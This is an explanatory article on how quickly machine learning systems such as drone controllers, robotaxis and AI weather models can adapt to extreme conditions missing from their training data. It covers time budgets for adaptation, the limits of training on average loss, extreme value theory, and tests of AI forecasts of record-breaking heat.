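# How fast machine learning systems can adapt to rare extreme conditions absent from their training data

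## What does it mean for a learning system to adapt in time?

Machine learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. They now fly drones, drive taxis, forecast weather and predict electricity demand. A drone hit by a sudden gust must correct its motor commands within moments or leave its path. A fleet of driverless taxis that meets flooded streets may have to stop altogether until the weather clears or engineers change the software. Waymo's fleet did so in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

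A learning system adapts when it changes its behaviour in response to conditions unlike those in its training data and restores acceptable performance. The time to harm is the time between the start of those conditions and the point at which a wrong response causes damage. A system adapts in time if it completes the whole change within that interval.

### Training and distribution shift

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy model of electricity demand might be demand = *a* + *b* × temperature, where *a* and *b* are the parameters. Training is a search for values of *a* and *b* that keep the errors small, on average, over past days with recorded temperature and demand. Real models have thousands or billions of parameters, but the idea is much the same. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) note in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a paper on mobile phone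 networks, that a deep learning system typically runs without further training once deployed.

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. If the toy model's training data cover days from −5 °C to 35 °C, mostly near 15 °C, they provide much evidence about mild days, little about hot ones and none about a day at 45 °C. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the situations in which the model is used.

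The two main kinds of shift are covariate shift and concept shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. In a concept shift, the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), changes, so an input that used to call for one answer now calls for another.

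*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates both covariate shift and concept shift with a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic produces counts that were uncommon in training, which is a covariate shift. A change in traffic patterns can also cause a concept shift, in which the same counts are followed by different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, so part of what the controller learned is wrong. The type of shift affects how fast the system can adapt, because after a covariate shift the old data are still correct, though incomplete, while a concept shift requires new evidence about the right answers.

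A gust is often a concept shift for a drone, because the drone cannot observe what changed. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds*, Kombo, Haseli and colleagues (2026) treat the wind as a disturbance that their drone cannot measure directly. The same position, tilt and command therefore lead to one movement in still air and another in wind. Matthiesen and colleagues point out more generally that a system observes far less than the full state of its surroundings, so normal and disrupted conditions can produce overlapping observations.

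This division no longer works for the most extreme conditions. The toy model's data include no 45 °C days, so there is no earlier relation between temperature and demand at that temperature to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined when training inputs and new inputs cover different ranges, and proposes a replacement that remains well defined. In practice, old data alone cannot show whether the familiar relation still holds in such conditions.

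### Rare, extreme and unprecedented events

A rare event is one that happens infrequently, and many rare events are harmless. An extreme event is a rare condition far from normal that can cause serious harm, such as record heat or a citywide power failure. An unprecedented event is an extreme event beyond anything in the available record. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) cites the Canadian village of Lytton, which reached 49.6 °C in 2021. That was 5.2 °C above the previous record, set in 1941, in observations that began in 1917. An event can also be unprecedented in its timing, like the floods in southwestern Nepal in October 2021, which came outside the monsoon season.

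An event is unprecedented only relative to some record, which may be short. Oxford's wettest month is still September 1774, with around 15% more rain than any other month since measurements there began in 1767. A model trained on Oxford's weather since 1950 would have no example of such a month, even though the full record contains one. Kelder and colleagues warn that with only a few decades of observations, the usual statistics of extremes can make unprecedented weather look impossible.

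Matthiesen and colleagues call an event anticipated if designers can predict it from past events or a reasoned analysis of threats, and unanticipated if nobody can predict it with any specificity while designing the system. An unprecedented event can still be anticipated. Kelder and colleagues argue that old records, climate simulations and physical reasoning can reveal much of the weather that now takes people by surprise. An event with precedents can also be unanticipated, since Matthiesen and colleagues count designers' oversights among the sources of unanticipated events.

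Designers can save a system time by preparing for conditions they anticipate. If they expect wind, they can prepare a drone's response before takeoff, leaving little to do in the air. Nearly all the work of adapting to an unexpected condition starts after onset, when time is limited.

### Three levels of adaptation

The fastest level, in-context adaptation, leaves every parameter unchanged. The model uses a memory of its recent inputs to infer a condition it cannot observe directly, and acts accordingly. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a controller for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) on 1,000 simulated aircraft, with random forces in place of wind, and report that it adjusts to unfamiliar drones within milliseconds. It can adjust this quickly because the slow part, learning how aircraft differ and how to respond, took place before the flight. This also limits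 the approach, because the memory is most useful for distinguishing conditions of a kind that training covered.

A system can also change its parameters while in use. Online learning updates a model step by step as data arrives, and test-time adaptation adjusts it using unlabeled inputs. The speed of adaptation depends heavily on how many parameters must change. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) judged that it was not yet possible to adapt a whole neural network on board a drone as fast as its control loop, which runs about 100 times a second. They therefore updated only a small set of coefficients. Kombo and colleagues similarly keep their main model fixed and train only three small networks in flight to correct its predictions.

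People can also redesign the system. Engineers study the failure, gather data, retrain or rewrite the system, test it and release a new version. They can change things that no automatic update can, including the sensors and the operating limits (the places, weather and other conditions in which the system may run), but they are slow. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) with the US road safety regulator after one of its cars slowed for floodwater but did not stop. According to the report, the company tightened its operating limits on the day of the incident, 20 April, but was still developing the final remedy when it filed on 6 May. A new version also does not guarantee adaptation in the sense above. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after a software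 update meant to fix the problem.

### The time budget

Adaptation has up to five stages, and their total has to be smaller than the time to harm:

detection + data collection + update + checking + rollout < time to harm

Detection establishes that conditions have changed, and data collection gathers enough examples from the new conditions to learn from. The update produces new parameters or new code, checking tests whether the result is better and safe to use, and rollout puts it in control. Adaptation time is measured from the onset of the condition, so late detection leaves less time for the later stages. If some stages overlap, the measure is still the elapsed time from start to finish.

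The levels differ in which of these stages they need after onset:

| Stage | In-context adaptation | Updating parameters in use | Redesign by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Usually no separate step; the memory changes with each input | A separate alarm, or continuous updating without one | Staff notice a failure or receive a report |
| Data collection | A short run of recent inputs | Enough new examples, often with their outcomes | Incident logs, new trials, simulation |
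| Update | None | Calculation of new values for some or all parameters | Retraining, new code or new operating limits |
| Checking | Before deployment only | An automatic test, if there is one | Test programmes and safety review |
| Rollout | None | A switch to the new parameters | Distribution to every vehicle or site |

Suppose a drone has 2 seconds before a crosswind carries it into a wall. Detection takes 0.1 seconds, data collection 0.5 and the update 0.2, so the new parameters are ready after 0.8 seconds. If checking and rollout are close to instantaneous, the drone has about 1.2 seconds to use them, and it adapts in time. If the update takes 5 seconds instead, the parameters are ready 5.6 seconds after the gust arrives. That is 3.6 seconds after the crash, so the adaptation fails however accurate the update is.

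The drone has slightly less time than the example implies, because an aircraft has momentum. Suppose it needs 0.9 seconds of thrust to stop its drift. A correction must then begin within 1.1 seconds of onset, which leaves only 0.3 seconds for checking and rollout. Skipping the check to save time is risky. O'Connell and colleagues warn that adapting a whole neural network can produce unpredictable outputs that make a drone unstable, so a hasty update may be worse than none.

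A faster computer would save the drone with the 5-second update, but not one that had to fly in the new wind for 2.5 seconds to collect enough data, since that drone would hit the wall even if its update took no time. Matthiesen and colleagues make the general point that adaptation time depends on more than computing power, because the system has to observe the results of its own actions in the changed environment. Some of those trial actions will be mistakes, and in a dangerous setting the mistakes can do the harm that adaptation was supposed to prevent. Forecasting systems have to wait for the outcomes they predict, so the error in a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can't be measured until tomorrow.

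Kombo and colleagues measured several of these stages on a real drone. Their system learns from a rolling store of data from the last 5 seconds of flight. The median update took 4.93 seconds, the median check took 1.77 seconds, and the median for the whole procedure was 6.74 seconds. If the update starts only once all the stored data comes from flight in the new wind, about 12 seconds pass between the wind's onset and a corrected model. The drone stays in the air during this time because a separate control loop issues a command every 20 milliseconds without pausing for the learning to finish.

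### Why the answer depends on the system and the event

Those 12 seconds were acceptable in a steady wind, where the drone hovered slightly out of place but under control. The invented drone beside the wall would not have had that long. So we can conclude very little from how fast a method adapts without knowing the deadline, which depends on the situation as much as on the machine.

Car engineers already work this way. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes the fault tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but judge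 subjectively when the hazard begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers set a threshold score for every applicable combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and effect, and the shortest interval they find for a hazard becomes its limit.

The standard's interval does not match time to harm exactly, because it starts when something in the vehicle's electronics goes wrong, whereas a flood or a heatwave can make a learning system fail even when every component works as designed. The subjective element remains, and is probably worse for an unprecedented event, because there are no past cases from which to measure how quickly harm follows. Matthiesen and colleagues cite a looser form of the same requirement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definition of resilience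 calls for recovery "in a time frame consistent with mission needs".

The same system can have very different deadlines for the same hazard. The road in Waymo's April incident had a speed limit of 40 mph, at which a car covers about 18 metres a second. If a flooded lane comes into view 100 metres ahead, the car has less than six seconds, and only a response it already has can help. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times reports that the city of San Francisco and Waymo had been discussing the forecast for days before the storms of late November. That left people ample time to take the whole fleet off the streets, but not enough to teach it to handle the water.

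## Why does ordinary training leave a system unprepared for rare extremes?

Ordinary training makes a model's errors small on average. A rare event has little effect on that average even when the training data include it, and often they don't. Giving rare examples more weight can help, but only if the data contain some.

### Training minimises an average

A loss is a number that measures how bad an error is. For the toy model of electricity demand, it might be the square of the gap between predicted and actual demand. With the parameters written θ, training on *n* examples minimises:

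average loss = (1/*n*) × [L(example 1, θ) + … + L(example *n*, θ)]

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, and *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2025) describes it as the main paradigm of machine learning today.

An event's share of the average loss depends on how often it happens and how large the loss is when it does. Suppose an event happens one time in a million and causes 1,000 times the usual loss. If the usual loss is 1, the event adds 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 to the average, while everything else adds almost exactly 1, so the event supplies about 0.1% of the total. A model that was perfect in the event but 0.2% worse in ordinary conditions would have a higher average loss, so training to minimize that average would not favor it.

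This matters only if the model can't do well on both ordinary and extreme inputs. Clémençon and Sabourin note that the ideal classifier, which gives the most probable answer for every input, is also the best one for extreme inputs. A classifier trained on real data isn't guaranteed to be, because its errors on the extremes are negligible compared with its errors on everything else. They add that the danger is greatest for models with a fixed, simple form. The toy demand model has such a form. If demand climbs steeply above 30 °C as people switch on air conditioners, a straight line can't fit every day, and training keeps the total error low by fitting the many ordinary days and missing the few hot ones.

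Squared error also pulls forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes, a drawback that *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes for storms. Suppose the same morning conditions lead to no rain nine times in ten and to 50 mm the tenth time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 5 mm, which is wrong every time and gives no warning of a flood.

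### Giving rare examples more weight

The obvious remedy is to give rare examples more weight in the loss. With a weight of 3, the one-in-a-million event above contributes about 0.3% of the average loss, and with a weight of 1,000 it contributes half.

Carpenter and colleagues gave intense events more weight when training HRRRCast, a machine learning model that forecasts storms over the United States. Over 90% of its training samples contain only weak events. They raised the weight smoothly from 1 to 3 as rain and radar echoes grew more intense, and forecasts of intense storms improved. A maximum weight of 5 added little for rain, and 3 was generally better for radar echoes. Some short-range rain forecasting systems use weights of up to 800, but Carpenter and colleagues kept theirs low because aggressive weighting can make forecasts less realistic. For the heaviest hourly rain they examined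 in these tests, 11.5 mm, the skill of single forecasts still dropped substantially after the first few hours.

Training a model to perform better on extremes can make it perform worse in ordinary conditions. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, measured this trade-off in wind forecasts for 124 weather stations. They focused mostly on calibration, which means that outcomes occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply. When they penalised poor calibration above 12.5 metres a second, a speed that about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded, their simplest model's calibration above that speed improved by 65%. Its overall calibration became 187% worse, though the forecasts stayed reasonably well calibrated overall. A gentler method, which gave extra weight to errors above the threshold, improved calibration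 there by 45% and made overall calibration 14% worse.

Wessel and colleagues also explain why the trade-off exists. If a model could represent the true probabilities exactly and had enough data, training with any sound scoring rule would lead to the same answer. Real models are imperfect, so the choice of rule determines where their errors fall.

Giving extreme weather more weight in training can make warnings worse. *TailWeather* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small network learned to correct the finished forecasts of FourCastNet, a global machine learning weather model, with more weight given to places and days with extreme weather. The correction cut the error in wind speed forecasts seven days ahead by 30–55%, but detection of extreme events got worse at every lead time, for every hazard and in every test year. The experiment was deliberately small and leaves the cause open,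 but it is a good reason to test warnings directly rather than infer their quality from average error.

Giving some training examples more weight may have almost no effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weighting changed the results early in training, but after enough passes through the data the networks were much like unweighted ones. A network that can classify every training image correctly has no mistakes left to shift from one class to the other. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained theoretically why the effect fades. Weather models don't fit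 their training data perfectly, which may be why weighting still made a difference to HRRRCast.

All these methods need examples of the extreme, preferably many. Clémençon and Sabourin show that the error bounds for learning from extremes typically shrink in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of extreme examples. If 100 of a million examples are extreme, 1/√*k* is 0.1, compared with 0.001 if the formula is applied to the whole dataset. Counting each extreme example 1,000 times doesn't reduce 1/√*k*, because *k* is still 100, and if the dataset contains no extremes, there is nothing to reweight.

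### How often the record has no example

*A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) defines the return period of a temperature as 1 divided by the probability that a year's maximum exceeds it. A once-in-100-years event so defined has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If years are independent, the chance that a 39-year record contains no such event is 0.99^39, or about 68%. For a once-in-1,000-years event, it is 0.999^39, or about 96%. A record would need to cover roughly 300 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one once-in-100-years event.

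Droughts and ocean cycles can last several years, so real years are not quite independent, and a warming climate changes the yearly probability. The calculation also applies to a single place. A global record contains many once-in-100-years events, but nearly all happened somewhere else, so they help only if the model can apply what it learned in one region to another.

Where a model has no training examples, its behaviour depends on its form. The toy demand model extends its straight line. Neural networks are less predictable. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that such models make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, which helps between known examples but leads to arbitrary behaviour where information is missing.

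Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, prove a result about how much damage the gap does. Let δ be the largest probability that any one example is extreme. A dataset of *n* independent examples then has at least probability *p* of containing no extremes whenever

*n* ≤ log *p* / log(1 − δ)

This is the same arithmetic as before. With δ = 0.001 and *p* = 0.95, it covers any dataset of up to 51 examples.

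Their theorem gives a minimum distance between the distribution of outcomes a model predicts and the true one, for models that are more accurate where they had data than where they had none. Let *E* be the model's net error over extreme conditions, weighted by their probability, and let *C* be the ratio of its net error in ordinary conditions to *E*, with *C* below 1. The distance is then at least (1 − *C*) × *E*. Better performance in ordinary conditions therefore can't make up for the model's errors about extremes. If the model becomes perfect in ordinary conditions, *C* falls to zero and the minimum distance is *E*.

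### Is online learning the only option left?

Matthiesen and colleagues argue that it is, at least among statistical methods. They focus on mobile phone networks that must keep working through disasters nobody foresaw.

They begin by giving the designer an unrealistic advantage: knowledge of the true probability of every situation. The average loss is then the sum of two parts, one from ordinary situations and one from the rare event D:

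R(θ) = ∫(outside D) L dP + ∫(inside D) L dP

Their Proposition 1 is that the second part shrinks to zero as the probability of D does. To prove it, they hold the loss in one event fixed and reduce the event's probability, which reduces its contribution in the same proportion. In the earlier example, lowering the probability from one in a million to one in ten million cuts the event's share from 0.1% to 0.01%. They conclude that no choice of loss function will make this kind of training prepare a system specifically for extremely rare events.

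Matthiesen and colleagues then consider real training, where the designer has only samples. Designers can give rare events more weight, but events this rare are unlikely to be in the data. The researchers also reject artificial examples as "a futile endeavour", because nobody can generate an event that nobody has thought of. That leaves learning from the event as it happens, and they call online learning "the only viable statistical ML strategy".

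Proposition 1 is correct, but it doesn't support a conclusion this strong, mainly because it holds the loss fixed as the event becomes rarer. Rarer disasters are often worse. A one-in-a-million event with a million times the usual loss supplies half of the average loss, and so does a one-in-ten-million event with ten million times the usual loss. If harm grows as fast as probability falls, the event's share never shrinks. A designer could therefore choose a loss function that gives catastrophes substantial weight in training. Matthiesen and colleagues reply that the probability of such an event is essentially impossible to compute, so nobody knows how large the penalty should be. That is a serious practical difficulty, though a rough penalty might still be better than none.

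When a rare event contributes little to the average loss, training does little to prepare a model for it specifically, but the model may still perform well if something it learned in ordinary conditions remains true. Matthiesen and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might handle a large class of these events, and that statistical learning theory, on which their analysis rests, does not adequately explain how well such models generalise. They still expect the most extreme events to require something beyond machine learning.

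They assert that synthetic data are futile but don't prove it. The claim is true almost by definition for events that nobody can anticipate, but designers can anticipate record heat. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025), for example, describes a model that generates heat extremes beyond those in its training record. The case for online learning is therefore much stronger for a failure nobody has imagined than for a hotter heatwave, and even then the learning takes up some of the time available before harm occurs.

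Chang and Sapsis propose another approach, which needs no extreme examples, real or artificial. It trains a model to fit the available data while also requiring its outputs to follow a specified distribution, including the probabilities of extreme values. They tested it on five problems whose training data contained no extremes, including turning coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones. Theory or unlabelled data can sometimes provide the distribution, but otherwise the designer has to assume one. If the assumed probabilities of extremes are wrong, the model learns to reproduce the error.

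### Estimating the tail with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of very large values from moderately large ones. It concentrates on the tail, the far end of a distribution where values are rare. Engelke and colleagues compare its central result to the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many different kinds of data follow the same bell curve. Tails have a common shape too. For most familiar distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

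P(excess greater than *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the probability once the value has passed the threshold. The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ controls how quickly large excesses become improbable. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). When ξ is negative, the excess has a maximum, and the probability beyond it is zero.

The shape matters a great deal. For σ = 1 and *y* = 5:

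| Shape ξ | Type of tail | P(excess greater than 5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Bounded | 0 |
| 0 | Light | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | Heavy | 3.1% |

If the temperature passes the threshold on one day in 100, it exceeds the threshold by more than 5 about once in 41 years on average with the light tail, once in 9 years with the heavy tail, and never with the bounded tail.

A statistician fits the formula by choosing a threshold and estimating σ and ξ from the *k* observations above it. A high threshold leaves few observations, while a low one lets in ordinary values that may not follow the formula. Short records make the estimates unstable. In *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, fits of a closely related distribution to 36 years of temperatures depended heavily on which years were in the sample, and the uncertainty was very large at long return periods.

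The 2021 heatwave in western North America, which broke Lytton's record, exposed this weakness. Two studies had fitted a related distribution, which describes yearly maxima, to temperatures from before 2021. Both fits had an upper limit below the hottest temperatures of 2021, so they gave those temperatures zero probability. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) attributed much of this failure to analysing stations one at a time or as a single regional average. They built a model that analyses 438 stations together and accounts for greenhouse gases, drought and other influences. When fitted only to data up to 2020, the model gave upper limits above more than 96% of the station highs of 2021. This is a fairly weak test, because it shows only that the model gave these temperatures a nonzero probability, and Zhang and colleagues designed the model after the heatwave.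 Still, the result suggests that neighbouring stations hold information about extremes that a single station's record lacks.

Even a perfect estimate of the tail would give only the frequency of an extreme, not the right response to it. An electricity company could learn that its city will reach 45 °C once in 50 years and still not know how much power people will use that day, or which districts to disconnect if there isn't enough. The 2021 heatwave shows that estimating how often an extreme occurs is a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues note that forecast centres predicted the temperatures well several days in advance, even though the statistical fits had ruled them out.

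Some newer methods use extreme value theory to predict outcomes from extreme inputs. Engelke and colleagues describe several that assume the relation between inputs and answers settles into a stable pattern as the inputs grow. In one version, only the proportions between the inputs matter, not their overall size, so a model can learn from the largest examples it has and apply the result to larger ones. That assumption would be risky for the electricity company. Demand may rise quickly between 35 °C and 40 °C and then level off once every air conditioner is running, or the heat may damage equipment and cut off power to part of the city. Data from milder hot days may contain no sign of either change.

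## Can a model handle an unprecedented event without adapting?

A model that already gives good answers in an unprecedented event needs no time to adapt. Weather forecasting is the best place to look for such models, because researchers there have tested models with fixed parameters on hundreds of thousands of broken weather records. The best current models forecast record heat at least as well as physics-based systems. They are weaker on extreme winds, and in the most carefully controlled experiment so far, a model failed on storms stronger than any of their kind in its training data.

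### The first global test

Physics-based forecasting solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. An AI weather model instead learns from past data to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, and repeats that step to forecast several days ahead. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each forecast starts from the latest estimate of current conditions, but the model's parameters do not change with the weather.

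Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, HRES. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied the 2021 heatwave.) They first posted their results in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and found the highest temperature in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Any later reading above that counted as a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

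In those numbers, each cell and each time counts separately, so one heatwave can supply thousands of records. A record for May can also be an ordinary temperature for July, in which case the training data contains many examples of such heat in the same place.

Over all of 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), and the gap was widest at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less with that margin.

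Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They argued that the models interpolate between past weather patterns, while the laws of physics still hold outside the historical record. They expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models train on the same history.

The training dates suggest that a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the poor forecasts of records. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may have had local precedents in that data. The developers had also fine-tuned an operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year, and it still did worse than HRES on the 2020 records.

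### Why squared error mutes extremes

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, so they give one forecast and no range. Developers usually train such models on squared error or a similar measure, which pulls forecasts towards the average outcome, as in the 5 mm rain forecast described earlier.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, use an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. The local record is 40 °C. Given everything known today, the temperature on the day in question follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Suppose a model must give a single number, *f*. Its expected squared error is:

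(*f* − 41)² + 1

The 1 comes from the unpredictability of the weather, and no choice of *f* can remove it. The other term is zero only when *f* is 41, so training pushes the model to forecast 41 °C every time, even though the temperature will exceed 43 °C about 2% of the time. The model will therefore never predict more than 43 °C, but this doesn't show that it can't, because its training rewarded it for predicting 41 °C.

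The effect gets stronger the further ahead the model forecasts. More outcomes become possible, their average moves closer to normal weather for the season, and the forecast map becomes smoother.

### Why choosing cases by outcome makes it look worse

Now suppose a researcher collects many days on which the forecast was 41 °C and the bell curve was right. Over all of them, the average error is zero. If the researcher keeps only the days that turned out hottest, the same forecast starts to look bad:

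| Days kept | Share of all days | Average outcome | Shortfall of the 41 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 41.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 84% | 41.3 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 16% | 42.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 2% | 43.4 °C | 2.4 °C |

The shortfall grows with the margin even though the forecast is ideal and has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that keeping only outcomes above a threshold makes an ideal average forecast too low, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the gap. They add that real data mix many forecast situations, so the proof doesn't predict the exact shape of the curve that Zhang and colleagues found. But the proof does mean that growing errors alone are not evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

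A test that includes only disasters rewards anyone who always predicts disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms, and in another test they chose cases in which the forecasts, rather than the observations, broke the record, but HRES still did better.

Neither selection alone nor the fact that HRES is a single run of a physics model can explain why it had smaller errors on records, so it must have had some other advantage. A single run forecasts one possible outcome rather than the average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, argue that this makes the comparison unfair, and that HRES has smaller errors on records because it doesn't shrink towards the average. Their argument holds for the number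 of records, since a run drawn at random from the bell curve would pass 43 °C about as often as the real weather does. But such a run would fall short on the selected days by the same average amount as the 41 °C forecast, because nothing ties it to the days that turned out hottest.

Part of that advantage probably came from the choice of reference data. As is customary, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against the conditions from which its own later forecasts start. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked every model against the same data. For heat records forecast two days ahead, HRES had a typical error of 2.27 °C against ERA5, while the three AI models had errors of 1.42–1.48 °C. When the same forecasts of the same events were checked against ECMWF's own starting conditions, HRES went from least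 to most accurate, with an error of 0.87 °C compared with 1.40–1.49 °C for the AI models.

By contrast, HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so the weakness of deterministic AI models on extreme wind is harder to attribute to the choice of data.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

An ensemble forecast avoids averaging possible outcomes into a single forecast. It is a set of forecasts, called members, that together represent the range of outcomes and their probabilities. Physics-based ensembles come from running the same model many times with small changes. Newer AI models such as GenCast and WeatherNext 2 also produce dozens of members.

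WeatherNext 2 trains on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X′*|

Here *y* is the outcome, and *X* and *X′* are two members picked at random. The first part is small when members are close to the outcome, and the second lowers the score when members are spread out. A model that puts every member at the average doesn't get that reduction. In the long run, the score is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the real ones.

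Most days are ordinary, so the plain CRPS is a poor test of extremes. A threshold-weighted version counts only the part of the forecast above a chosen value *u*:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ from *u* to ∞ of [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the value is at most *z*, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) is 1 if the outcome *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. Raising every forecast and observed value below *u* to *u*, then computing the ordinary CRPS, gives the same result.

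In the example of Van Velthoven and colleagues, *u* is the 40 °C record. The bell curve has 16% of its probability below 40 °C, all of which moves to 40 °C. They consider two outcomes, 43 °C and 38 °C. The formula gives these scores for their forecast and for two forecasters who always predict a single value (lower is better):

| Forecast | If it reaches 43 °C | If it reaches 38 °C | Long-run average if the bell curve is right |
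|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Always 38 °C | 3.00 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Always 43 °C | 0 | 3.00 | 1.93 |

A test on record days alone might rank a forecaster who always predicts 43 °C first. The threshold-weighted score also covers days without a record, so the false alarms count against that forecaster, who comes last. The threshold is also set from past data, so nobody picks the cases after seeing the outcome.

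### The reversal of October 2026

Wessel and colleagues used scores of this kind to evaluate forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability that a record will be broken, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physics ensemble three days ahead.

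In London on 19 July 2022, the midday temperature was higher than any member of the physics ensemble had predicted, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models, especially WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

Wessel and colleagues also tested a standard statistical correction for the physics ensemble, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction fixed much of the problem, reducing the share of records above every ensemble member's forecast to 9–16%, but it overcorrected. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as the corrected forecasts implied, compared with 1.48 times for the raw ensemble and 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. The AI models still scored better on measures that count both misses and false alarms.

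Both the AI and physics ensembles do worse when checked against weather stations. At 5,778 stations, 50–52% of heat records exceeded even the highest member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. A forecast for a whole grid cell probably smooths out some local heat. The AI models still do better than the physics model, although none of them trained directly on the station data.

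Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the records it was tested on may therefore have had local precedents in its training data from 2018 to 2021.

Van Velthoven and colleagues set a stricter test by measuring records against 1979–2021, which covers the training years of all four AI ensembles they examined. Training ended in 2018 for GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), in 2019 for ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, and in 2021 for WeatherNext 2. The test still wasn't equally hard for every model, because a record just above the local 1979–2021 maximum may be far above any local value in data that end in 2018.

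They also raised the threshold past the record in steps. The unit was the standard deviation of the yearly maxima for that place and month, so a record two units deep is far outside local experience. This is how much better the four AI ensembles scored than the physics ensemble on heat:

| Lead time | Threshold at the record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18–34% | 55–62% |
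| 10 days | 2–10% | 26–46% |

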